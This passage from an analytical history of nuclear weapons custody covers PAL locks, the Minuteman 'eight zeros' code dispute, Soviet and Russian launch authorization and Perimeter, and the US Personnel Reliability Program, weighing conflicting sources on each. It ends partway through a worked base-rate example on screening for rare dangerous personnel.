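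NATO's planners had worried mainly that an ally might fire at the Soviet Union too soon. In 1974 the possible target was another NATO member, and the danger came partly from rival forces inside one country. The few American custodians could not have held off either army. The Pentagon took about two more years to finish fitting locks to its tactical weapons. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Kennedy's advisers had meant as a temporary measure.

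### Eight zeros

Memorandum 160 did not cover missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* put off a decision about them until a feasibility study was ready. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary in 1963, told Blair, the former launch officer, in January 2004 that he had personally made sure the Minuteman missiles got locks.

When Blair told McNamara that the Air Force had installed the locks but that every crew knew the combination, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair explained in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay an authorized one. His launch checklist in the early 1970s instructed the crew to make sure that nobody had accidentally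 dialed in a digit other than zero.

After press reports revived the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also stressed, as quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), that crews must first enable a missile and then launch it from two separate centers, with codes that the centers do not store.

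In 2015 Blair responded by citing the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition says that the eight code wheels on the enabling panel will be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on that panel, and the checklist had no step for entering a code first. The March 1978 edition has a new step in which the crew inserts an unlock code.

According to its declassified history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews and to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. It therefore decided to remove the enabling code from the launch control center and install a panel that would work only with a code from a launch order. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the same arrangement today.

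Blair's argument is stronger. The command removed the code from the centers in 1977, so it must have been there before, and the Air Force's point that centers do not store codes describes only the later system. The Air Force's denial may still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available, so the zeros may have been the setting that released this code rather than the code itself. In either case, the crew needed nothing from outside to enable their missiles.

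Some of Blair's other claims are weaker. Kennedy's 1962 directive was about weapons in NATO, though press accounts of Blair's story say that the Air Force violated its spirit. Blair's 2004 column suggests that an article he co-wrote in 1977, on terrorists seizing launch centers, helped bring about the change, but the command's history gives crew numbers and sleep as the reason. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) adds that the Minuteman device was not strictly a PAL. The Minuteman panel controlled only the launch, whereas a PAL is part of the weapon and stays with it if someone takes the warhead off the missile.

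America's own launch officers were not the main concern behind PALs, but Wiesner's third aim explicitly included American forces. Bellovin therefore goes too far when he writes that PALs had nothing to do with those officers.

### The Navy and Britain

The United States Navy kept its weapons at sea without working PALs throughout the Cold War. An enemy is unlikely to capture a warship's nuclear weapons, no foreign troops share custody of them, and a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. If the crew needed a separate code that never arrived, the missiles most likely to survive an attack would be useless. The Navy relied instead on its launch procedure, which involves many of the crew, until 1997, when it put the captain's key in a coded safe.

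None of this protected against misuse by the ship's own officers. The Navy's reasons apply only to theft and foreign custody, and it trusted its captains not to misuse the weapons.

Britain fitted no code locks to the weapons it built itself. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had been armed with a key like one for a bicycle lock. In the 1960s the government's chief scientific adviser had urged ministers to adopt PALs. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from shore, which lets them retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government in London.

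The American services had also resented the distrust that the locks implied, but Congress and the president overruled them because allied troops stood next to the weapons. Britain's own bombs had no foreign custodians, and no British body pressed for locks as the Joint Committee had in Washington.

### What the lock adds to the second person

A second technician can stop a wrong act only if he is competent, attentive and loyal. A PAL does not depend on the people beside the weapon having these qualities, because two custodians who conspire, or soldiers who overpower them, still lack the code.

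A PAL does little against accidents. Stevens reports that Sandia deliberately kept locks and safety devices separate, partly because a lock should open soon after a valid order, so that the weapon is ready, while a safety device should prevent detonation until the crew has committed the weapon to its target. These needs conflicted when the Air Force put a new B61 bomb on alert under old F-4 fighters that could not send its safety signal in flight. Stevens had wanted the loading crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which would have kept the safety device working until then, but the Air Force chose to keep the bombs on alert with one of their two safety devices bypassed.

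People still decide who holds the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency higher headquarters could give it to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready for use as in 1962, but control would again depend on one officer. Units may also unlock weapons early. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff and relied on a separate coded switch to prevent an unauthorized release.

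The codes therefore need their own two-person rule, and the Pentagon had one by 1964, when two teams managed them. But the second person checks that a colleague follows the written procedure, and the Minuteman procedure called for zeros, so an officer would have had to correct a colleague who dialed in a secret number.

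## Soviet and Russian control: party, security service and General Staff

American officials argued for decades about how far to trust the people who handled nuclear weapons, whereas Soviet leaders distrusted them from the start. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a 1998 paper for an American commission on missile threats, Blair calls tight central control a core value of Russian political and military culture. He thinks the safety features of the Soviet command system often exceeded American standards. Most of these features kept warheads, codes and commanders apart so that nobody in the field could use a weapon without Moscow's authorization. Such safeguards protect better against disloyalty than against a loyal officer misreading what is happening, as a submarine captain apparently did near Cuba in 1962.

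Few Soviet documents on the subject are public, and historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### From the atomic ministry to the 12th Main Directorate

The first Soviet weapons, like the first American ones, came in pieces that specialists had to assemble. For about a decade, the industry that built them also stored and assembled them and delivered them to the troops, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. From June 1953 the atomic industry had its own ministry, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that releasing a weapon to the military would have taken a joint decision by the political and military leaders.

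In 1958 the government gave this work to the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense. Podvig describes the directorate as a new structure, while Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007) says that Stalin created it in September 1947 to supervise nuclear tests. An existing test organization probably took on custody in 1958. The directorate still has that job. Rosatom, the state nuclear agency, makes the warheads, hands them to the directorate, and takes them back for dismantling.

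The United States moved custody from civilians to soldiers at almost the same time, but American warheads went to the units that would use them. The Soviet Union gave its warheads to a separate directorate of the armed forces, which kept them in its own depots. Bomber regiments had no nuclear bombs, and the early missile units stood on duty without warheads. If the leadership had ordered nuclear use, the directorate's troops would have taken the weapons from storage to a designated point and fitted them to the missiles or loaded them onto the aircraft. A rebellious commander would therefore have needed help from a unit outside his own chain of command.

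Warheads could not be stored separately from the weapons of ships at sea or, later, from missiles that had to be ready in their silos. Nuclear torpedoes and ship-based missiles began entering service in the late 1950s, and the crew had custody of any that a ship carried to sea. From the second half of the 1960s, the specialist units installed each warhead on a missile in its silo and then handed the armed missile to the launch crew.

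Keeping the weapons apart made the force slow, which Soviet planners accepted because they expected a long crisis before any nuclear war. It also kept weapons from being involved in accidents. By all indications, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for tests, so no Soviet crew could lose a bomb on patrol as the B-52 crew did over Goldsboro. Podvig knows of no accident involving the shorter-range weapons, though he says some may have gone unreported.

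### Did the KGB hold the warheads?

Western analysts long thought that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had custody of the warheads, including Stephen Meyer, an MIT political scientist who wrote about Soviet nuclear operations in the 1980s. In Podvig's account, which draws on the directorate's semi-official history, the KGB never held them. That history may exaggerate the directorate's role, but Podvig has no interest in doing so, and his account explains more of what is known about how weapons reached the troops.

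The older view was an understandable mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *12th Main Directorate* describes the directorate as effectively invisible to the public in Soviet times. State security had been deeply involved in the atomic program under Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief. CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* reports that purges of security officers after Beria's execution in 1953 reduced their presence in the nuclear complex. An analyst who knew about Beria but had never heard of the directorate could easily have assumed that state security kept its earlier role.

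The KGB may still have had some weapons of its own. In the 1990s a Russian presidential adviser said that factories had made small demolition devices for it in the 1970s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose*. If he was right, the KGB had a special stock for sabotage, but that would not mean it had custody of the wider arsenal. It is also unclear whether the KGB helped control the codes. Blair's 1998 paper lists this possibility with a question mark.

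### Officers who watched officers

Early Soviet weapons had no coded locks. The General Staff, the high command of the armed forces, distributed authorization codes to units in advance. Orders came through ordinary military channels with a code, which the unit compared with the one it held. Like the American sealed authenticator, this check could not stop a disloyal crew that already had a warhead.

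The party and the security service watched the crews. Soviet ships and regiments had a political officer, a deputy commander who ran political instruction and answered to both his commander and the Communist Party apparatus. KGB counterintelligence officers also worked among the troops and recruited informers. Both kinds of officer looked for signs of disloyalty, whereas the second technician in an American team also has to spot technical mistakes, such as a cable in the wrong socket.

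### Submarine B-59

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, at the height of the missile crisis, American warships tracking one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. It surfaced that night with its batteries exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently came close to using the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and many retellings credit him with stopping Savitsky. The witnesses disagree about when and how this happened.

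*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the account that Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on B-59, gave to a Russian journalist. In Orlov's version, the submarine was still underwater when Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now" and die without disgracing the navy. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

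Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012. As the National Security Archive (2022) relates it, Savitsky had already surfaced and was on the conning tower with Arkhipov when he became convinced by American aircraft and searchlights that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

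Arkhipov avoided the question in his only known public statement, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He described planes 20 to 30 meters overhead and cannon fire alongside the boat, and said the captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening. He said a commander in that position might have dived instinctively and never learned that the shots were warnings. He did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when citing the headline of Mozgovoi's 1995 article on the incident, which he resented as an attack on the armed forces.

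Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later gave their recollections. The Archive takes these as evidence that the order to dive and fire was given, although neither man saw what happened on the tower. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, takes them as support for Orlov's account that Savitsky gave the order while still submerged. Unless Savitsky called for the torpedo twice, one version of the timing must be wrong. The official record does not settle the question, because the commanders' draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, does not mention the incident.

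Peace News also says that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. The popular story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote depends on such a rule, but the evidence for the rule is weak. Orlov describes a consultation, Ketov describes no vote, and the Archive, discussing Arkhipov's talk, writes that a commander was certainly authorized to use his weapons in war. Because the weapons had no coded locks, only the crew's refusal could have stopped a launch he ordered.

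Ketov heard the story from others, but it is probably the closest account of what Arkhipov did. Savitsky was a loyal officer ready to die for his country, so a check on loyalty would have found nothing wrong with him. Arkhipov corrected Savitsky's factual mistake because he could still see the American ships when Savitsky had turned away, and as the brigade's chief of staff he had the standing to call him back. The brigade had only one chief of staff, so its other three submarines sailed without him.

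### The General Staff's codes and the three briefcases

In the second half of the 1960s a government commission decided that Soviet forces should be able to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which required a command system that could survive the first explosions. The system's designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They also aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though nobody could have tested whether they succeeded.

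Their central idea was to split the order in two. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and a separate "preliminary command" has to connect it first. Podvig relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer and specialist in command systems, and reconstructs the sequence under a suspected attack like this:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and officers at the General Staff's command center check it.
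2. The duty officer sets up a conference call among the political and military leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz.
3. If the leaders agree, they send the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases", whose code name is Cheget. This connects the channels but launches nothing.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
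5. The leaders can then order a launch or decide not to respond.

Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, a larger communication system that links everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. When the leaders order a launch, the General Staff adds a code that proves the order genuine, a code for the chosen plan, and the release codes. The missile crews do not hold the release codes beforehand. Minuteman crews have worked under a similar rule since 1977.

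According to Blair, the General Staff can also launch land-based missiles by remote control from its own war rooms, without the crews. That removes the danger of a disloyal launch officer, but also the chance that a crew will notice something wrong with an order. Blair also cites a CIA report from the 1990s which warned that alternative command centers outside Moscow might hold the codes, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own.

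### Whether two or three must agree

The briefcases belong to the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. In Soviet times, the Communist Party's general secretary had one instead of the president. Podvig believes the conference call has to include all three men, though he says there is no reliable information about who must be on it. He is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

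*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, gives a more precise rule for a first strike. The system accepts a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal, which normally comes from the early-warning network. For a first strike, staff at the central command post must generate the signal manually, on the orders of both the president and the defense minister. After a real warning, the president decides on the advice of the other two.

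In his 1998 paper, Blair puts the number lower still. He writes that the General Staff needs permission from the president, the defense minister or the chief of the General Staff, so any one of them would do. He adds that the General Staff could launch without political permission because it holds the codes.

The accounts describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Three people confer, but none of the accounts shows that all three must consent. The best-supported rule is that two must act together to begin a first strike. That rule is weaker after an alarm, when the president has the signal he needs and only minutes to decide. The officers who keep the codes may also be physically able to launch without either of the two people the rule requires. Podvig cautions that the current Russian procedure may differ from the Soviet one.

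### August 1991: the briefcase disappears

A coup soon tested how the system handled disloyalty at the top. On August 18, 1991, a group of senior officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, supported them and held the other two briefcases. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the testimony that the briefcase officers gave to prosecutors.

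Nine General Staff officers had come to Crimea with Gorbachev, and three at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his house. At 4:32 in the afternoon all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to a local exchange, which stopped answering after five o'clock. The officers took orders only from the president, but the KGB guarded the grounds and controlled the telephone lines. Their commander in Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, was told the next morning that a rock slide had caused the failure. He had just learned of the coup from the radio and linked the failure to it. That evening the officers flew back to Moscow with a terminal whose memory was blank.

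Blair wrote in 1998 that Yazov and Moiseev held the power to launch for three days during the August 1991 coup. But Tsypkin, citing Yarynich, reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases once the president's had vanished. The heads of the missile force, the navy and the air force had reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from issuing commands. Boldyrev testified that the whole system was disabled without the president's terminal, but the head of the military-industrial commission told prosecutors that the General Staff could still have retaliated without the president.

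Tsypkin's version is more detailed and better sourced, and it is probably nearer the truth. But officers who spoke after the coup failed had good reason to say that they had resisted it. In both versions the technical barriers held, and the weakness was in the people around them. The KGB, which existed partly to detect disloyalty, cut off the commander in chief, and the General Staff's officers accepted this out of long habit.

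President Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin then gave some of its former functions to its main successor, the FSB, but kept the leaders' bodyguards and communications in a separate service that answered only to him.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole, climbing to about 1,500 kilometers, and came into view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

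The next day Yeltsin said that he had used his briefcase to confer with the military. Blair accepted the story in a 1998 paper and called the incident the most serious of its kind. He wrote that Russia's nuclear commanders had never before begun counting down to a decision on whether to launch. By his account, officers took about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was harmless, finishing a couple of minutes before the deadline for deciding.

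Blair later gave a very different account in *Mad Fiction* (2014), based on what a senior general on duty that day in the Strategic Rocket Forces told him. According to the general, the staff called off the alarm before anyone contacted Yeltsin, who re-enacted the event soon afterward to look strong during the war in Chechnya. Podvig also doubts that anyone activated the briefcases on January 25. He says no disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it, and he cites evidence that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later.

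These two accounts are not fully independent, because Podvig's evidence for the demonstration is a message from Blair. The general is anonymous, and an officer of the missile force might prefer a story in which his service handled the alarm without fuss. Even so, the doubters have the better case, since Yeltsin was the main source of the dramatic version and gained from it. If the conference took place, the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage, and there is no account of them doing so.

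Soviet officers had learned to distrust their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile force command centers. Only one, a division-level center, obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as an error. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov showed the same skepticism in 1983 when he reported a missile warning as false. Such skepticism protects against a mistaken launch, but it could also lead officers to ignore a real order.

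### Perimeter and its crew

A system that keeps all authority in Moscow fails if an enemy destroys Moscow first. American presidents dealt with the same danger to Washington by giving generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Blair writes that Soviet leaders found such predelegation abhorrent. They instead dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter, a backup channel that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand".

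Perimeter relies on command rockets that carry radio transmitters. After takeoff, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, each would broadcast the launch order and authorization codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch with no action by their crews. If the central command post has lost contact with the leaders, a reserve post may act, but only on several conditions:

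- the leadership must already have given permission, probably along with the preliminary command;
- sensors must have detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory;
- the post must have established that the leaders and, for the reserve post, the General Staff's central command post are out of reach.

Requiring permission in advance keeps the reserve crew from acting on its own initiative, and requiring explosions guards against a false warning. Requiring a loss of contact keeps the crew from overriding leaders who are alive and have decided to wait. The last two conditions are not independent, though, because a single nuclear accident near a command center could produce an explosion and cut communications at once.

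Sources differ on how much the crew decides. Blair called Perimeter "quasi-automatic" in 1998 and in 2014 described an apparatus that automated retaliation. Soviet planners originally considered a fully automatic mode, in which the command rockets would have launched by themselves if the leaders had switched Perimeter on and no order to stop arrived within a set time. They rejected it partly because they might have been unable to stop the process. In the 1980s officials also discussed switching on an automatic mode in a period of threat and warning the adversary that they had done so. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that this idea lacked support and that the system never operated in such a mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide, though outsiders do not know how much freedom that person would have.

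Podvig's account is more convincing, because it rests on documents about the choice. It also qualifies Blair's contrast with the United States. A reserve crew that may launch once certain conditions hold has received authority in advance, as an American general did. The Soviet version gave that authority to fewer people, made it temporary, and tied it to sensors as well as human judgment. This arrangement could make restraint easier, because leaders who trust a backup to retaliate after their death have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

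### Russian weapons in Belarus

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station shorter-range nuclear weapons in neighboring Belarus. In June he said the first warheads had arrived. Russia had supplied Belarus with Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, and had helped adapt some Belarusian aircraft. Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko later spoke of several dozen warheads. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because warheads are small and normally stay in storage.

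When the Russian and Belarusian defense ministers signed an agreement in May 2023 on basing Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, Russia's minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that Russia would keep control of the weapons and of any decision to use them. Lukashenko has sometimes talked as if the decision would be his. Shoigu's statement is more credible because it fits long-standing practice. The 12th Main Directorate keeps the warheads for Russia's shorter-range weapons in its own depots, away from the missiles and aircraft, and Russia has no obvious reason to give an ally's forces more control than its own. Under the same arrangement, Belarusian crews would have missiles and aircraft but no warheads until Moscow released them.

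Belarus can presumably veto the use of weapons on its own aircraft by refusing to let its pilots fly, as NATO hosts can. It has no such veto over Russian units that fire from its territory. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig's website, has reported a joint Russian-Belarusian exercise with non-strategic nuclear forces. Neither government has explained who guards the outside of the depots. If Belarusian troops do, the Russian custodians would depend on their hosts, as the Americans did at the Jupiter sites in 1962.

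## The Personnel Reliability Program: vetting the people

In 1958 an American sergeant at RAF Sculthorpe, a base in eastern England used by the US Air Force, threatened to shoot at a nuclear bomb. The standoff ended without an explosion. Accounts differ on how long it lasted and how dangerous it was. A bullet could have set off the bomb's ordinary high explosive, which would have killed people nearby and, if the core was inside, scattered plutonium. A nuclear explosion was much less likely, because the high explosive has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides to cause one.

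Soviet political officers looked for disloyalty, but the sergeant at Sculthorpe posed a different problem because the Air Force had trusted him near its weapons. It was already worried about such cases. Abrams, a Stanford physician, writes that in 1957 and 1958 the Air Force asked a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists how far human weakness undermined nuclear safeguards. They concluded that good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that nothing could safeguard every act involving a weapon.

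Eli Flyer, an Air Force psychologist, found that recruits who had not finished high school were more likely to be discharged as unsuitable. The Air Force set up a screening system for people with nuclear duties, and in November 1962 the Defense Department issued a regulation on such screening for all the armed forces. The system became the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

### Who needs certification

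The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which the Pentagon amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints them and adds the service's own requirements. Both divide nuclear jobs into two classes:

- **Critical positions** are for people who have access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed, who can directly or indirectly cause its use, or who handle items such as lock codes and sealed authenticators. Missile crews, bomber pilots and the technicians who modify weapons all hold critical positions.
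- **Controlled positions** are for people who have access but lack that knowledge, who control entry to weapon areas, or who guard weapons under arms. Crane operators and loadmasters on transport aircraft are examples.

Clerks and cooks in the same units need no certification, but generals do if they serve on the airborne command post that can launch Minuteman missiles. Commanders must review their list of positions that require certification every year and keep it as short as the mission allows. The Air Force now runs a parallel program for its armed security forces and calls the two together the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. The Pentagon must also ensure that NATO allies whose personnel have access to American weapons run an equivalent program.

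The Pentagon does not consider an uncertified visitor to have access to a weapon while certified people who could detect a wrong act are escorting or watching him, so the two-person rule takes the place of vetting.

### From candidate to certified technician

Air Force technicians chosen for critical positions undergo a background investigation and must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, while controlled positions require only Secret. The technicians must fill in a new security questionnaire every five years, and the government checks their records continuously in between. Those who later move to certain jobs in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests.

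Medical staff trained for the program then read her health and dental records, in full if she has never held a nuclear job. They must evaluate her further only if the records are inadequate. The unit reviews her personnel file, and she takes a drug test, which can be taken as late as 30 duty days after her certification. Finally, the certifying official, usually her unit's commander, interviews her in person. He may not combine this interview with the routine briefing for newcomers.

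The certifying official then decides whether the person is dependable, mentally alert, emotionally stable, good at the job and positive about nuclear duty. Doctors determine which medical facts bear on the person's reliability, but they only advise. The Department of Defense makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for judging fitness and tells him to use "overall common sense judgment". A more senior officer, the reviewing official, certifies the certifying official and checks his decisions to remove people.

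This arrangement helps because the commander knows the job and sees the person at work. But it also gives the decision to someone who needs enough people to fill his shifts.

### Watching, reporting and removal

Once the technician is certified, her commander must observe her often and consistently, and supervisors and colleagues must tell him about anything that may affect her reliability. Medical staff must notify him immediately if a doctor prescribes a drug that could impair her judgment. She takes a drug test every calendar year. If she spends more than 60 days where nobody can evaluate her, for example on deployment, the unit screens her records for that period and the commander interviews her again before she returns to nuclear work.

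She must also report on herself. Before any treatment, she has to tell medical staff that she is in the program, and she must report outside care that may affect her reliability, including online consultations. Colonel Zannis Pappas, who managed the Air Force's nuclear and missile careers, gave the example of a pending divorce, which people in the program must report even though others in the service might not need to. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes his rule of thumb, "when in doubt, report it".

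The commander weighs this information under nine headings, from personal conduct, debt and crime to mental disorders, alcohol and misuse of computer systems. Most headings come with mitigating circumstances. He may, for instance, overlook debts that followed a divorce or a medical emergency. Some findings leave him no choice, however. He must remove anyone who:

- has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks;
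- has sold or grown illegal drugs, including cannabis;
- has a severe substance use disorder;
- has failed or abandoned prescribed treatment for alcohol use disorder;
- has lost their security clearance;
- has lost the certifying official's confidence.

The Air Force adds a positive drug test that an investigation has confirmed. The rule about lost confidence is odd because it requires the commander to act on his own doubts, which leaves him wide discretion.

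If the commander has a doubt he cannot settle at once, he suspends the technician from nuclear duties. He must suspend her for any suspected suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension lasts up to three months, and he can extend it in three-month steps, up to a year in total. Under Air Force rules, he may return her to duty as soon as the reason for the suspension is gone or no longer affects her reliability, but if the problem persists, he must complete her removal before the year ends.

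Decertification is permanent removal from the program. The commander has 15 working days to give the member written reasons, and the reviewing official then has 15 more to examine the case and announce a decision. If the official agrees, the decertification goes on the member's permanent record. The member can ask for reconsideration, but only Air Force headquarters can reinstate them. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder must complete intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a psychological evaluation before reinstatement.

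### What Abrams found

Abrams's 1986 study remains a rare outside account of how the program worked in practice. About 120,000 people had access to American nuclear weapons at the time. From 1975 to 1984, the program covered an average of 112,000 people a year, all of whom had passed its screening. The services decertified 51,199 of them over the decade, or about 5,100 a year.

The share of people removed depends on how long each person stayed in the program. If everyone had stayed for one year, about 1.1 million people would have been in the program over the decade, and the services would have removed 5 percent of them. If everyone had stayed for four years, the total would have been 280,000 and the share removed would have been 18 percent.

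Abrams breaks the removals down by cause. The last row of this table is the remainder after subtracting his figures. Under the rules of the time, it should cover mainly removals for negligence, crime and poor attitude.

| Reason for decertification | All services, 1975–84 | Air Force, 1977–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 33% (about 16,900 people) | 26% |
| Alcohol abuse | 9% (about 4,600) | 11% |
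| Psychological, behavioral or physical traits | 22% (about 11,300) | 22% |
| Other reasons | 36% (about 18,400) | 41% |

Drugs and alcohol together led to an average of about 2,150 removals a year over the decade, but 1,400 in the year before Abrams wrote. The fall probably reflects less drug use as well as fewer people caught. In a 1980 survey of more than 15,000 American service members, 27 percent reported using drugs in the previous 30 days. After a crash on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* in 1981, autopsies found traces of marijuana in six dead deckhands. The Navy then began testing urine on a large scale, and marijuana use dropped sharply.

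Abrams concluded from the removals that the screening was imperfect and that many unstable people were handling nuclear weapons at any time. The removals are better evidence for the first claim than for the second. A high removal rate can mean that the screening let in too many unsuitable people or that supervisors spotted trouble early. A low rate would be just as ambiguous, because supervisors could be missing problems. Many of those removed were not unstable in any ordinary sense, since a broken leg or a bad attitude could disqualify someone.

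He also pointed out that drugs and alcohol caused 42 percent of removals in the nuclear force, compared with 27.5 percent of discharges in the Army in Europe. This comparison is weak because the shares depend on what else each organization removed people for, and because nuclear commanders had to act on substance abuse that an ordinary unit might have tolerated.

His criticisms of the procedure are stronger because they do not depend on these figures. A doctor could clear a candidate by reading a file, without meeting him. Clinics kept mental health records separately for confidentiality, so the file might not show that he had received treatment. Secrecy could also keep the doctor from knowing what job the candidate would do. The program scheduled no review after certification and relied on colleagues to report one another despite friendship and peer pressure.

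Some commanders kept people they had reason to remove. In 1969 an Air Force major testified that he had left three guards on nuclear security duty, although he knew they had psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. For three months, an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements. In another missile battalion, investigators heard of 125 marijuana users, 23 of them in the PRP. The 23 kept their positions because nobody had hard evidence against them.

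John Walker, a Navy communications specialist in the program, was a more serious failure. He served on a Polaris missile submarine and led a ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968. Observers looking for drunkenness or depression are unlikely to notice a competent spy.

Abrams proposed a physical examination and a psychological interview for every candidate, a standard personality test, and regular checks by outside psychiatrists, who would not share a commander's need to keep his unit staffed. The Pentagon has since adopted only some of his proposals, and now requires drug testing and trains the medical staff who screen candidates. But the commander still conducts the interview, the doctor still starts with the candidate's file, and the current rules do not require a standard personality test for everyone or routine outside review.

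### Why people keep quiet

The program depends on people reporting their own problems, even though they can lose their jobs for doing so. If a missile officer seeks help for heavy drinking and a doctor diagnoses alcohol use disorder, he will at least be suspended. If he is decertified, he loses the work he trained for, and the decision stays on his record. If he says nothing and his colleagues do not notice, he keeps working. People with serious problems therefore have the most reason to keep quiet, and others may avoid a doctor or counselor who could help them while their problems are still small.

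The Air Force tells commanders that decertification is not a punishment and does not necessarily make someone unsuitable for other work, but that is probably little comfort to an officer whose career is in missiles. The Air Force also encourages reporting by treating a failure to report as a possible reason to doubt a person's reliability, though this threat works only if people expect someone to find out.

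In February 2014, weeks after an exam-cheating scandal among missile officers became public, the Air Force announced that it was rewriting the program's manual to set one standard for every base. Lower headquarters would no longer be allowed to add their own rules, and new medical guidance would focus on whether people were physically and mentally fit for duty. Pappas said that the program had become too bureaucratic and again stressed that it belonged to commanders.

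The Air Force justified these changes as a way to cut paperwork, after a 2013 Defense Science Board review and complaints from airmen. In 2012 the program had taken nearly 38,000 hours of work at its bases for more than 12,000 people, or about three hours each. The Air Force did not present the changes as a remedy for people's fear of reporting, but applying the same rules at every base could still have encouraged reporting by making the consequences easier to predict. The main deterrent remained, because a report could still end in decertification.

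Some current rules reduce the penalty for honesty more directly. The Air Force forbids commanders from using the program to remove people solely to avoid risk. A victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially. If the victim's reliability may be affected, the medical authority can recommend a suspension without telling the commander about the assault.

### Screening for a rare danger

Even if everyone were honest, a screening program would have trouble finding people who might deliberately misuse a weapon, because they are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in a force of 100,000 are dangerous in this way, and that the screening catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe people.

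| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Kept | 1 | about 94,990 |

The commander removes about 5,009 people to catch nine, so a removed person has only about a one-in-560 chance of being dangerous, and one dangerous person stays. In general, if a fraction *p* of the force is dangerous, and the screening catches a fraction *s* of the dangerous people and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the safe ones, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

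*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

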